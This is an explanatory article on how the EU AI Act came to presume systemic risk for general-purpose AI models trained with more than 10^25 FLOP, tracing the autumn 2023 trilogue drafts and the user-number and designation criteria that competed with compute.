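# How the EU AI Act came to presume systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, and the criteria that competed with it in the 2023 negotiations

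## Training compute, foundation models and the AI Act negotiations in autumn 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Most of its rules cover AI systems, the finished products that people and organisations use, and are stricter for riskier uses. One chapter instead covers general-purpose AI models, such as the language models underneath chatbots, and grades them by capability. The Parliament's research service draws this contrast in *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. The Council and the Parliament added the chapter to the Commission's proposal.

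The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities" when its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The provider of such a model, usually the company that developed it, has extra duties. Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change the figure, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026.

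Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers in the stricter tier must also evaluate the model, partly through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. "Systemic risk" means a large-scale risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and can spread through the many products built on one model. The Act exempts open-source developers from two of the Article 53 duties, but only while their models stay outside the stricter tier.

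### FLOP and training compute

A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits scaled by a power of some base. Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation. The legal definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is slightly wider, covering any "mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers.

FLOP counts the operations a computer has performed, while FLOPS, with a capital S, is the number it performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example with the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

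Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes a large amount of data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, and it rises with the number of parameters and the quantity of data. Which activities count toward the total is debatable, because developers continue to refine a model after the main training run.

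The final Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP. A Council draft of 28 November 2023 used 10^26, as did a US executive order a month earlier. The Commission's 2025 guidelines adopted 10^23 as a rough sign that a model counts as general-purpose. Each step in the exponent multiplies the quantity by ten. For each quantity, the table gives the number of A100 chips needed to reach it in one week at full rated speed, and the cost at the rate Heim and Koessler assume.

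| Training compute | Compared with 10^25 | A100 chips for one week | Cost of the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | one hundredth | about 530 | about $70,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | equal | about 53,000 | about $7 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | ten times | about 530,000 | about $70 million |

Real projects need more of both. Chips do not sustain their rated speed through a training run. Heim and Koessler assume that a newer chip, the H100, rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. Their figures also leave out staff costs and all computation before or after the final large run.

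The compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes roughly twenty months, so in 2023 setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^26 meant that the rule would reach the leading models about twenty months sooner.

Training compute could interest a legislator because it was linked to how well a model performed. Researchers had found that models trained with more compute had lower loss, a measure of prediction error, and models with lower loss tended to perform better on practical tasks. The relationship between compute and loss, known as a scaling law, was observed in past models and is not guaranteed to hold for future ones. Larger models also did worse on some tasks, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still describe compute as a "very crude proxy" for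 risk, because the links from compute to loss, from loss to capability and from capability to risk are each imperfect.

### The three institutions and the trilogue

EU laws of this kind must be approved in the same form by the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council, which consists of ministers from the member states. Both amend the proposal made by the Commission, the EU's executive. Their negotiators then work towards a common text in trilogues, closed meetings in which the Commission also takes part. The Council is represented by its presidency, which rotates among the member states every six months. Spain held it in the second half of 2023.

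To make concessions beyond its mandate, the presidency consults national officials in a working party and then asks the Permanent Representatives Committee, where the member states' ambassadors sit, for a revised mandate. It does this in written notes, in which it sets out a compromise and asks the governments how flexible they could be. Two such notes are central to the history of the threshold: the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 17 October, and another with the same title (2023), dated 28 November. Both are strong evidence of what the presidency was prepared to offer, but weaker evidence of what the Parliament said in the negotiations, because they are one negotiator's briefings to its own side.

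The first two trilogues took place on 14 June and 18 July 2023. At the third, in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October, the presidency hoped to settle three disputed topics, including how to classify AI systems as high-risk, but settled none. The fourth, on 24 October, began without any draft articles on foundation models, the negotiators' usual term at the time for large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The presidency had only a description of possible "landing zones" to discuss. The next trilogue was due on 6 December, which left about six weeks to turn that description into law. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reported that lawmakers hoped to finish before the end of the year, ahead of the 2024 European elections.

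### Two starting positions

The Commission's original proposal tied obligations to an AI system's intended use. A tool for screening job applicants could be high-risk, while a spam filter would not be. This approach suits general-purpose AI poorly because the same language model can write poems or rank job candidates, and its developer may not know how it will be used.

The Council of the European Union kept its focus on systems and risky uses. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contained a new Article 4b, which extended certain requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI systems that might serve high-risk purposes. These requirements would apply only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the likely effects, and specified how they applied in an implementing act, a form of secondary law over which the member states keep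 close control. According to the cover note, one advantage was that governments would "keep the final say". The ambassadors agreed this text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the ministers adopted it unanimously on 6 December.

General-purpose AI was already widely discussed when the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. Article 28b of the Parliament's text applied to the models inside AI systems. It placed duties on the providers of all foundation models, which the text defined as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text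 Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), the article did not cover firms that only used such a model, though other parts of the Act might still apply to them.

Providers would have had to comply before putting a model on the market, whether they sold it alone or inside a product. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* said that models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have to leave the market immediately if the May 2023 version were already in force. The law firm's forecast may have been alarmist, but it conveys how much the Parliament was asking of every foundation model, including small ones.

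The two sides disagreed about whether to regulate AI systems or the models underlying them, and about whether to set out the duties in the Act itself or leave them to secondary law. Neither text classified models by training compute.

### Why a tier suited both sides

In October the presidency proposed two tiers of rules for foundation models. Providers of all foundation models would have transparency duties, such as documenting the training process, evaluating the model and informing the firms that build on it. Providers of what the presidency called "very capable foundation models" would also have to submit to testing by vetted outside experts, run a system for assessing and reducing risks, and accept compliance checks by independent auditors. The names and details changed more than once before December, but the division into a broad lower tier and a narrow upper one remained.

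The tier seems to have been a trade between the Parliament and the Council. The Parliament kept binding rules on models themselves, whatever product a model ended up in. The Council could confine the expensive obligations to a few developers, and the October plan also preserved its approach to general-purpose systems in high-risk uses. When the presidency presented the merged text to the governments on 28 November, it stressed that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations". The notes do not explicitly describe the tier as a trade, so this is an inference from the two mandates and from how the presidency promoted the result.

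The presidency also argued on the merits that some models had capabilities nobody yet fully understood, and that these models warranted closer attention because they could harm public health or, through mass disinformation, democratic processes. This argument left open which models it covered.

### Defining, presuming and designating

A definition states what makes something a member of a class. A presumption treats one easily checked fact as sufficient for membership until someone shows otherwise, and a designation is a decision that a particular thing belongs. For example, a tax code could define residents as people whose lives centre on the country, presume that anyone who spent more than 183 days there is a resident, and let the tax office rule on individual cases.

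The AI Act does all of this for its upper tier, and the number 10^25 appears in only one of the steps. The Act defines high-impact capabilities without a number, as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI ...". Read literally, this definition raises the bar as the most advanced models improve, so a model that qualified one year might not qualify two years later.

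Applying such a definition directly requires a reliable way to measure capability. In the October note, the Council of the European Union's presidency told the member states that the tools to predict and measure the capabilities of the strongest models did not yet exist, and that researchers had turned to proxies such as training compute. Recital 111, part of the final Act's explanatory preamble, likewise describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

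The Act presumes that a model presents systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue at the same time that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*. If the Commission finds the argument unconvincing, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier. A model below the threshold is not presumed to be free of systemic risk and can still meet the definition on other evidence.

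The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It judges whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using criteria that include the quality or size of the training data and the number of business and end users.

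In practice, these devices differ in who has to do the persuading. With a definition alone, a regulator who wanted a model in the tier would have to show that it ranked among the most capable. Under the presumption, the provider has to argue that its model should be left out. With designation, the Commission has to justify including the model, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

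The rival triggers of autumn 2023 therefore worked in different ways. In its 28 November draft, the presidency of the Council of the European Union used training compute to presume high-impact capabilities and the number of registered business users to presume a significant impact on the EU market. Capability evaluations would have tested a model against the definition itself, while the authorities could decide to include a model that met neither numerical threshold.

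## How the proposed tiers changed between October and December 2023

The Spanish presidency's outline of 17 October sorted general-purpose AI into three groups. The deal of 8 December had two tiers, and the stricter one had a new name, different duties and different triggers. In between, the presidency, the Parliament's negotiators and the Commission each circulated their own versions. Most were discussion papers, and only the presidency's text of 28 November became the basis for a formal Council mandate.

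In the table, "compute" means training compute, and "reach" means how widely a model is used in the EU market.

| Date in 2023 | Who proposed it | What was in the stricter tier | Triggers | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Council presidency | Very capable foundation models and, separately, general-purpose systems used at scale | Compute or an AI Office decision for models; user numbers for systems | Outline for feedback |
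| 5 to 7 November | Council presidency | "High-impact" foundation models | Left to the Commission to define within 18 months | Draft articles |
| 8 November | Parliament's co-rapporteurs | High-impact foundation models | Training data size, parameters, compute, benchmarks | Reply to the presidency |
| 19 November | Commission | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Compute, at first | Compromise proposal |
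| 28 November | Council presidency | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Capabilities (presumed from compute), reach, AI Office decision | Basis of the mandate of 1 December |
| 6 December | Compromise text for the trilogue | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Capabilities (presumed from compute), AI Office decision | Working text |
| 8 December | Parliament and Council | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Capabilities (presumed from compute), designation | Provisional agreement |

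### The October outline

The presidency of the Council of the European Union set out possible compromises in the second annex of the October note. It wanted early feedback on them from the governments and did not yet ask for a mandate.

The presidency suggested defining a foundation model as one "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". Implementing acts would later set the benchmarks for showing that a model met this definition. The Parliament's June definition had also mentioned training on broad data at scale, which the presidency left out.

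Before releasing any foundation model, a provider would have to document its internal red-teaming, in which the developer's own testers look for weaknesses, and evaluate the model with standardised tests. After release, the provider would also let firms building on the model test it. Authorities could demand the documentation if they received an alert. Separate copyright duties would include publishing a summary of the training content.

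Very capable foundation models were those whose capabilities "go beyond the current state-of-the-art" and which people might not yet fully understand. Read literally, this definition excluded the best models already on the market, since they were the state of the art. The presidency also proposed a compute threshold that would match the strongest models expected in 2024 or 2025, but it named no figure.

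The outline already contained the presumption, the provider's right to contest it and the power to include models below the threshold, all of which reached the final Act. A new AI Office would use that power only in exceptional cases, notably if scientists had flagged a model and an investigation followed. The presidency also suggested measuring the amount of training data and the number of high-risk AI applications that relied on the model. Providers registering a high-risk system would have to name the foundation model it used, so that these applications could be counted.

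For these models, external red-teaming and risk assessment would begin before release and be repeated if the provider retrained the model. The AI Office would vet the testers and receive their results. The independent compliance checks would come after release and cover only the transparency duties. The presidency admitted that knowledge of systemic risks was still evolving, so it proposed a forum in which providers would draw up a voluntary code of conduct on risk assessment. At this stage, the code would supplement the legal duties.

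The October plan also set duties for general-purpose AI systems used at scale, which were finished products built on foundation models. The presidency was concerned that wide adoption might itself raise the risk. Systems would qualify based on their number of users, and their providers would face the same external red-teaming and risk assessment as providers of very capable models. The list of duties for these systems did not mention compliance checks, but elsewhere in the annex the presidency gave the AI Office power to carry them out on widely used systems as well. A provider could seek an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. The duties could also extend to a smaller system if its risks could not be adequately handled at the model level.

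A rule carried over from the Council's 2022 position would also apply to every general-purpose system, however few people used it. The provider would have to state whether it allowed customers to use the system for high-risk purposes. If it did, the system would have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, possibly in an adapted form. Otherwise, the provider would have to detect and prevent such use.

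The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, described the plan as "three-tiered". The description is a little misleading, because the groups were not successive levels. Very capable models were a subset of foundation models, but widely used systems were products, and a popular product could run on a fairly ordinary model. A company that made both a leading model and a popular chatbot could have fallen into both of the stricter groups.

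### From outline to draft articles

At the trilogue on 24 October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on the tiers, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023). Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* also reported headway. However, the presidency of the Council of the European Union told the governments in a note of 24 November that the negotiators had explored possible compromises on foundation models and general-purpose systems but had agreed on neither. They did settle how to classify high-risk systems, which the previous trilogue had failed to do.

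The presidency produced draft articles on 5 November. The best available summary is *AI Act at risk* (2023), an account of the talks by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The definition of a foundation model again mentioned a large amount of training data. All providers would supply technical documentation and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models, which the presidency now called "high-impact", would also enter them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits.

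According to Taylor Wessing, the November draft did not specify which models counted as the most powerful. The Commission would define them through secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. In October, the presidency had proposed a presumption based on compute, though it gave no number.

On 7 November, the Spanish presidency proposed that the Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, with power to demand access to a model and impose sanctions, according to Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). For high-impact models, the Commission would rely on adversarial evaluations by internal or qualified external red teams. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* also mentions a scientific panel, the body that would later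 issue qualified alerts. The presidency also wanted to abolish exemptions for open-source models, according to the journalist Mangin in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*.

Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteurs who led the Parliament's work on the Act, circulated their reply among fellow members on 8 November. According to press reports, it named four criteria for the high-impact tier: training data size, parameter count, training compute and benchmark performance. According to Taylor Wessing, the disagreement was about who should decide the boundary. The Parliament considered it too important to leave to secondary legislation and wanted it in the Act itself.

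Data, parameters and compute describe how a developer built a model, and the developer knows them before release. Benchmark results measure capability more directly. The list did not include user numbers, although they had been central to the October plan for widely used systems.

### The breakdown of 10 November

At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, governments objected to the plans. The next day, negotiators for the Council and Parliament held a technical trilogue, a preparatory meeting below the political level. Table.Media reported that Parliament's representatives left the room together because the Council presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Taylor Wessing combines the two meetings under 9 November, but DLA Piper also dates the breakdown to 10 November. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who left. In IAPP's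 *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he said he would have put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%".

France and Germany had led the resistance, and Italy joined them. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted a code of conduct for foundation models instead of rules in the Act, with penalties only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Developers would publish data sheets on their models, and the Act would concentrate on general-purpose systems and their uses. Their proposal would have left the Act with no stricter tier for models.

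The presidency now faced opposition in both the Council and the European Parliament. On 21 November Table.Media expected statutory rules on foundation models to fall short of a qualified majority in the Council, the weighted majority of governments needed to pass a law. It also reported that the three governments' proposal had met with rejection in Parliament. Benifei had said on 15 November that leaving foundation models to a future AI body and to implementing acts might break the deadlock, but added that "delegating is not the desired scenario".

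### The Commission's compromise of 19 November

The Commission circulated its own text the day after the joint paper. Taylor Wessing says this text kept the tiers but softened the rules. The text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and treated general-purpose AI systems separately. All providers would document how their models worked, for example in short standardised descriptions called model cards.

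Under the proposal, providers of models that posed a systemic risk would have additional monitoring duties, and that risk would at first be measured by computing power. This returned compute to the text after two weeks in which the tier had no settled criterion. Codes of practice would show providers how to comply, but the proposal did not mention sanctions.

Negotiators from the three institutions discussed the proposal on 21 November but reached no agreement. Taylor Wessing nevertheless concluded that the proposal had become the new basis for the talks. Under it, the Parliament would keep a tier in the law, and the governments would get codes written with industry.

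Parliament and the presidency were still far apart a week later, at a technical meeting on 27 November. Members of the Parliament wanted binding rules for systemic-risk models on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and environmental impact. They also suggested criteria that could change with the technology. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

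### The Council text of 28 November

The next day, the presidency of the Council of the European Union sent the ambassadors a text that went further than that reply suggested. It contained legal duties for every provider of a general-purpose model and additional ones for the stricter tier. Providers could demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice, and those that did not follow it would have to show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. In October the code had been a supplement to legal duties, and the three governments' paper had then proposed it as a full substitute for them. The presidency's text kept the duties in law and made the code the expected way to meet them.

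Those duties were lighter than the October ones and no longer included external red-teaming by vetted testers or independent compliance checks. A provider in the stricter tier would assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against attack and help the Commission prepare codes of practice. All providers, not only those in the stricter tier, would have to evaluate their models.

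The description of the strongest models also changed. In October, "very capable" models had to go beyond the state of the art. The later definition of high-impact capabilities only required a model to "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is a lower bar, at least on paper, because it includes the leading models of the day.

A model could enter the tier through its capabilities (presumed above 10^26 FLOP), through its reach, or by a decision of the AI Office. The list did not join these conditions with "and" or "or", so it was unclear whether a model had to meet all of them. The next article made clear that it did not, because it required notification from any provider whose model met the capability or the reach condition.

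The December agreement included all four of the co-rapporteurs' criteria. Compute became the basis for presuming systemic risk, while parameters, training data and benchmarks were among the factors for decisions on individual models. The agreement left out the number of high-risk applications built on a model, a criterion the presidency had suggested in October.

The presidency also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that did not pose a systemic risk.

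The ambassadors considered the proposals in two batches, on 29 November and 1 December. The second batch included the proposals on foundation models, and Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* reported the ambassadors' approval of them on 1 December. For the first time, the presidency could negotiate on the tiers with formal backing from the governments.

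### Why three groups became two

The group for general-purpose systems used at scale had disappeared by 28 November, and probably earlier. Taylor Wessing's summary of the 5 November draft mentions no such group, and includes duties for general-purpose systems only where a customer licensed the system for a risky purpose. The summary may have omitted the group, so this does not prove that the presidency had dropped it by then.

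The presidency did not explain the change in any of its notes, but the October annex contains a likely reason. The presidency wrote there that the relationship between reducing risks in models and in systems needed "further consideration". Two sets of rules, often applying to the same companies, required external red-teaming and risk assessment, and nobody had worked out which should take precedence.

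In an October 2023 lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for systems at scale. It argued that nobody had identified a specific risk from such systems and that the tier overlapped with the rules for very capable models. Google wanted special rules for general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications.

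The outcome for systems was close to what Google had asked for. But in the same paper Google called compute and user numbers unsuitable as thresholds, and the presidency used both in its next formal text. Lobbying may have helped to remove the group, but the presidency had already noticed the problem of overlap, and the governments' demand for lighter rules also favoured removing one of two similar regimes.

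The November text kept the number of business users as a test of wide use, but applied it to models rather than to systems as in October. Systems kept only the duties tied to high-risk uses and to passing information to downstream firms.

This changed who would be responsible for the duties triggered by popularity. Under the October plan, a company that licensed another firm's model and turned it into a hugely popular assistant could itself have faced red-teaming and risk assessment. Under the November text, those duties could fall only on the model's provider.

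The presidency also drafted an explanatory passage on products inside very large online platforms and search engines, which already had to assess systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The presidency proposed to presume that the corresponding AI Act duties had been met unless significant new risks emerged, so the risks of some of the most widely used products would be assessed under the Digital Services Act.

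### The text of 6 December and the final deal

The negotiators' next version, dated 6 December, is titled *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*. According to its header, its changes are marked against the second version of a Commission compromise proposal. This is consistent with Taylor Wessing's report that the Commission's text had become the basis for negotiation, but much of the wording matches the Council text of 28 November.

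Reach, previously a separate route into the stricter tier, became one factor in AI Office decisions and part of the definition of systemic risk. The compute threshold fell to 10^25 FLOP. A model now qualified for the stricter tier if it met "any of the following criteria", which removed the ambiguity in the November list.

The text appears to have been edited in haste. An AI Office decision still depended on capabilities or impact equivalent to "points a) and b)", although point (b) was now the AI Office decision itself. The final Act corrects this cross-reference. In the annex of criteria, the old reach condition was numbered 4 in the middle of a lettered list.

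The duties in each tier also changed. Model evaluation moved from the lower tier to the stricter one, which also required adversarial testing and reporting on energy consumption. Risk assessment now covered the development of a model as well as its release and use. In the technical documentation, only providers in the stricter tier had to describe their evaluation strategies and adversarial tests.

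Open-source models were exempt from most of the rules, but not from those of the stricter tier. Whether a model fell into that tier therefore mattered more than it had a week earlier, and the lower compute threshold brought existing models closer to it.

A provider would now have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model would meet the conditions, even if it did not meet them yet. The Commission would now update the thresholds through delegated acts, over which the governments have less control than over implementing acts. The presidency had intended to insist on implementing acts but had warned the governments that it might have to give way.

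Negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI by early Thursday, 7 December, according to IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), relaying a report by the news site Euractiv, described a text that kept both tiers and the compute trigger and extended energy reporting to all models.

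Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, analyses a leaked text that the presidency distributed the same day. She compares the tiers with the Digital Services Act, which places general duties on all online platforms and heavier ones on the largest. She likens the right to contest classification to one in the Digital Markets Act, which lets large technology firms dispute their status as "gatekeepers". She suggests that negotiators included this right because they knew so little about the systemic risks of highly capable models. The presidency had already proposed a similar right in October.

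The trilogue ended on 8 December with agreement on all the political issues. Technical work continued in January, and on 26 January 2024 Belgium, which by then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, sent the full text to the ambassadors for endorsement. The text kept both of the 6 December version's routes into the stricter tier. Providers of general-purpose systems had to give firms building high-risk products the information those firms needed to comply, and no longer faced extra duties for having popular systems.

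## User numbers as a trigger

The presidency's October plan for popular AI systems and its November rule for popular models both depended on counting users. Such a rule has to specify who qualifies as a user, who does the counting, when the total becomes known and what happens once it passes the threshold. Neither draft specified all of this. Both used figures from existing EU law on online platforms, but the developer of an AI model often cannot see its users as a platform company usually can.

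### The October figures

In the October annex, the presidency of the Council of the European Union suggested that a general-purpose AI system was "used at scale" if it had 10,000 registered business users, meaning developers, or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, which mark unsettled text in Council drafts. The presidency offered them as alternatives but did not explain when to use each one.

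The presidency thought the calculation "straight-forward" for systems offered through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a system running on the provider's computers. Customers usually need an account, so the provider has a list of them. Counting was harder for a system provided as a "library", presumably software that developers download and run themselves. The presidency admitted that nobody had yet worked out a method for this and left the details of the calculation to implementing acts.

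The new AI Office would have supervised any system that passed the threshold, leaving ordinary AI systems to national authorities. The system's provider would have had to arrange external red-teaming and risk assessment, and might also have had to pay a levy towards the Office's extra staff.

### The November rule

In its draft of 28 November, the presidency of the Council of the European Union dropped the end-user threshold and applied the business-user threshold to models. The draft presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU's internal market once it was available to 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. That impact was enough to put the model in the stricter tier, whatever its capabilities or training compute.

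The provider would have had to count the users and notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. All the duties of the stricter tier would have applied unless the provider persuaded the Commission that its model, exceptionally, posed no systemic risk.

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts training, but it can't count a model's customers until after release. Under the November rule, a model could have entered the tier months after release, when thousands of firms had already built on it. The draft also specified no period for counting users and no way for a model to leave the tier if it later lost its customers.

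The user threshold fitted poorly with the draft's definitions, which described a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The provider of a popular but unremarkable model could have argued that its model lacked such capabilities and so, by definition, posed no systemic risk. If the Commission had accepted this argument, the user threshold would have added very little to the compute threshold.

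### Precedents in platform law

The presidency gave no source for its figures, but both appear in the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates "gatekeepers", large technology companies that other businesses depend on to reach their customers. The law presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. Kutterer compared the right to contest classification in the two laws, and the wording supports the comparison, since both the Digital Markets Act and the November draft call for "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The draft was very probably based on the earlier law.

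The AI Act drafts set a much easier test to meet than the Digital Markets Act, under which the full presumption applies only to a company whose service has exceeded both user figures in each of the last three financial years. The drafts required only one figure, and they counted registered users, some of whom may have opened an account and never returned.

The phrase "significant impact on the internal market" also changed its meaning. In the Digital Markets Act it is a separate condition, which a company is presumed to meet if it offers the service in at least three member states and has had either an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. The November draft tied the same phrase to 10,000 business users alone, so a start-up with modest revenue could have met the condition.

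The Digital Services Act also has a threshold of 45 million users, roughly a tenth of the EU's population. A platform or search engine above it qualifies as "very large" and takes on extra duties once the Commission designates it. Providers count their own users and must publish average monthly figures at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023). The Commission can also use other data.

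That guidance deals with many questions that the AI Act drafts left open. A platform's active users include anyone who sees its content, with or without an account, and the traders and advertisers who supply it. On a search engine, only people who enter a query and see the results count. Providers should try not to count the same person twice on different devices, but the law does not allow them to track people to do this. They may leave out bots they can identify.

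Both laws regulate services, where the number of users directly affects the harm. Illegal content does more damage when more people see it, and a company becomes a gatekeeper because so many businesses and customers meet on its service. A model, by contrast, is a component. The same model may run inside a search engine, a bank's internal software and a homework app, and its developer may know little about the people using any of them.

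*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws a related distinction between the "horizontal" spread of risks among users, which the Digital Services Act's user threshold concerns, and the "vertical" spread from a model into the services built on it, which the AI Act concerns. The number of business customers is a rough measure of vertical spread. This may be why the presidency kept the figure of 10,000, and not the 45 million, when it turned from systems to models.

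### From a separate route to one factor in a decision

The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December removed the user threshold as a separate route without giving a reason. Its reference to "points a) and b)" is left over from the November list, in which point (b) was the user route.

The final Act corrects that reference but keeps the word "impact" from the older rule. The Commission may designate a model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a), although point (a) covers only capabilities. In the November draft, "impact" corresponded to the point on reach, which was later deleted.

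Reach also became part of the definition of systemic risk. In the 6 December text, a systemic risk had to have a significant impact on the internal market because of the model's reach, "and" actual or foreseeable negative effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Read literally, this excluded a dangerous model that few people used. The final Act uses "or" instead, so the impact on the market may come from either the model's reach or such negative effects, and wide use is no longer essential.

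Wide use is probably not sufficient either. The definition still requires a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and Hacker and colleagues conclude that a model must have these capabilities to belong in the tier. They regret this because they think less advanced models can also cause systemic harm. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues put more weight on other provisions, including recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. They argue that the Commission could lawfully consider reach alongside other criteria. If the Commission designated an ordinary model mainly for its popularity, the provider would have a serious argument against the decision.

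The figure of 10,000 remains in Annex XIII, which lists the criteria that the Commission must consider before it designates a model. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the annex presumes if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another is the number of registered end users, but the annex sets no threshold for it. The remaining criteria concern the model itself, including its size and capabilities.

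A model with 10,000 business users therefore does not enter the stricter tier automatically. Reaching that number settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still weigh the others before deciding. The provider does not have to notify the Commission on reaching the number either, because the duty to notify applies only to models with high-impact capabilities.

The mistake is easy to make because the November draft made entry automatic, subject to rebuttal, and recital 111 of the final Act still describes it that way. According to that recital, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Recitals help to interpret an EU law but cannot add a condition that its articles leave out.

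### An open model and a hosted model

Two hypothetical models show what a count of registered business users can miss. Neither is among the most advanced, and both used far less than 10^25 FLOP in training.

The developer of the open model has published its weights (the trained parameters), so anyone can download and run it without an account. Only 300 European firms have registered with the developer, to receive technical support. But other companies have built the model into chatbots that 20 million people in the EU use every month, often to ask about health or politics. The largest of these chatbots has 8 million users.

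The hosted model is available only through its developer's API. It has 12,000 registered business customers in the EU, who use it to tidy up product descriptions and sort email. Their own customers never interact with it.

| Rule | Open model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| October outline | No extra duties: each chatbot is a separate system, and none has 45 million users | Extra duties, unless the provider obtains an exemption |
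| 28 November draft | No presumption, with 300 registered business users | In the stricter tier, unless the provider rebuts the presumption |
| Final Act | In the stricter tier only if the Commission designates it | The same, but the Commission starts from a presumption of high market impact |

The November draft would have put the model with trivial uses in the tier and left out the open model that millions of people consulted. The AI Office could have tried to add the open model by decision, but the draft's criteria for such decisions covered parameters, data, training cost and benchmarks, and did not mention users.

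The draft also did not specify with whom a business had to register. If the customers of every company hosting the open model counted, the total might have passed 10,000, but the developer would have had no reliable way to know. The example is deliberately extreme. A leading commercial model is likely to have many registered customers and many end users, so it matters less which of the two is counted.

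Röttger and colleagues propose a count that would solve most of these problems. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only read its output. Every company offering access to a model, including companies that didn't develop it, would report each month how many people had sent it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up the reports for each model. By this count, the open model has about 20 million users and the hosted one about 12,000.

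The companies that run the chatbots have to report because figures from an API alone can be far too low, since one API customer may be a firm whose app serves a million people. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and other public signs of popularity as substitutes because they do not measure how many people use a model in a given month. They also reject surveys, because most people do not know which model, let alone which version, they are using.

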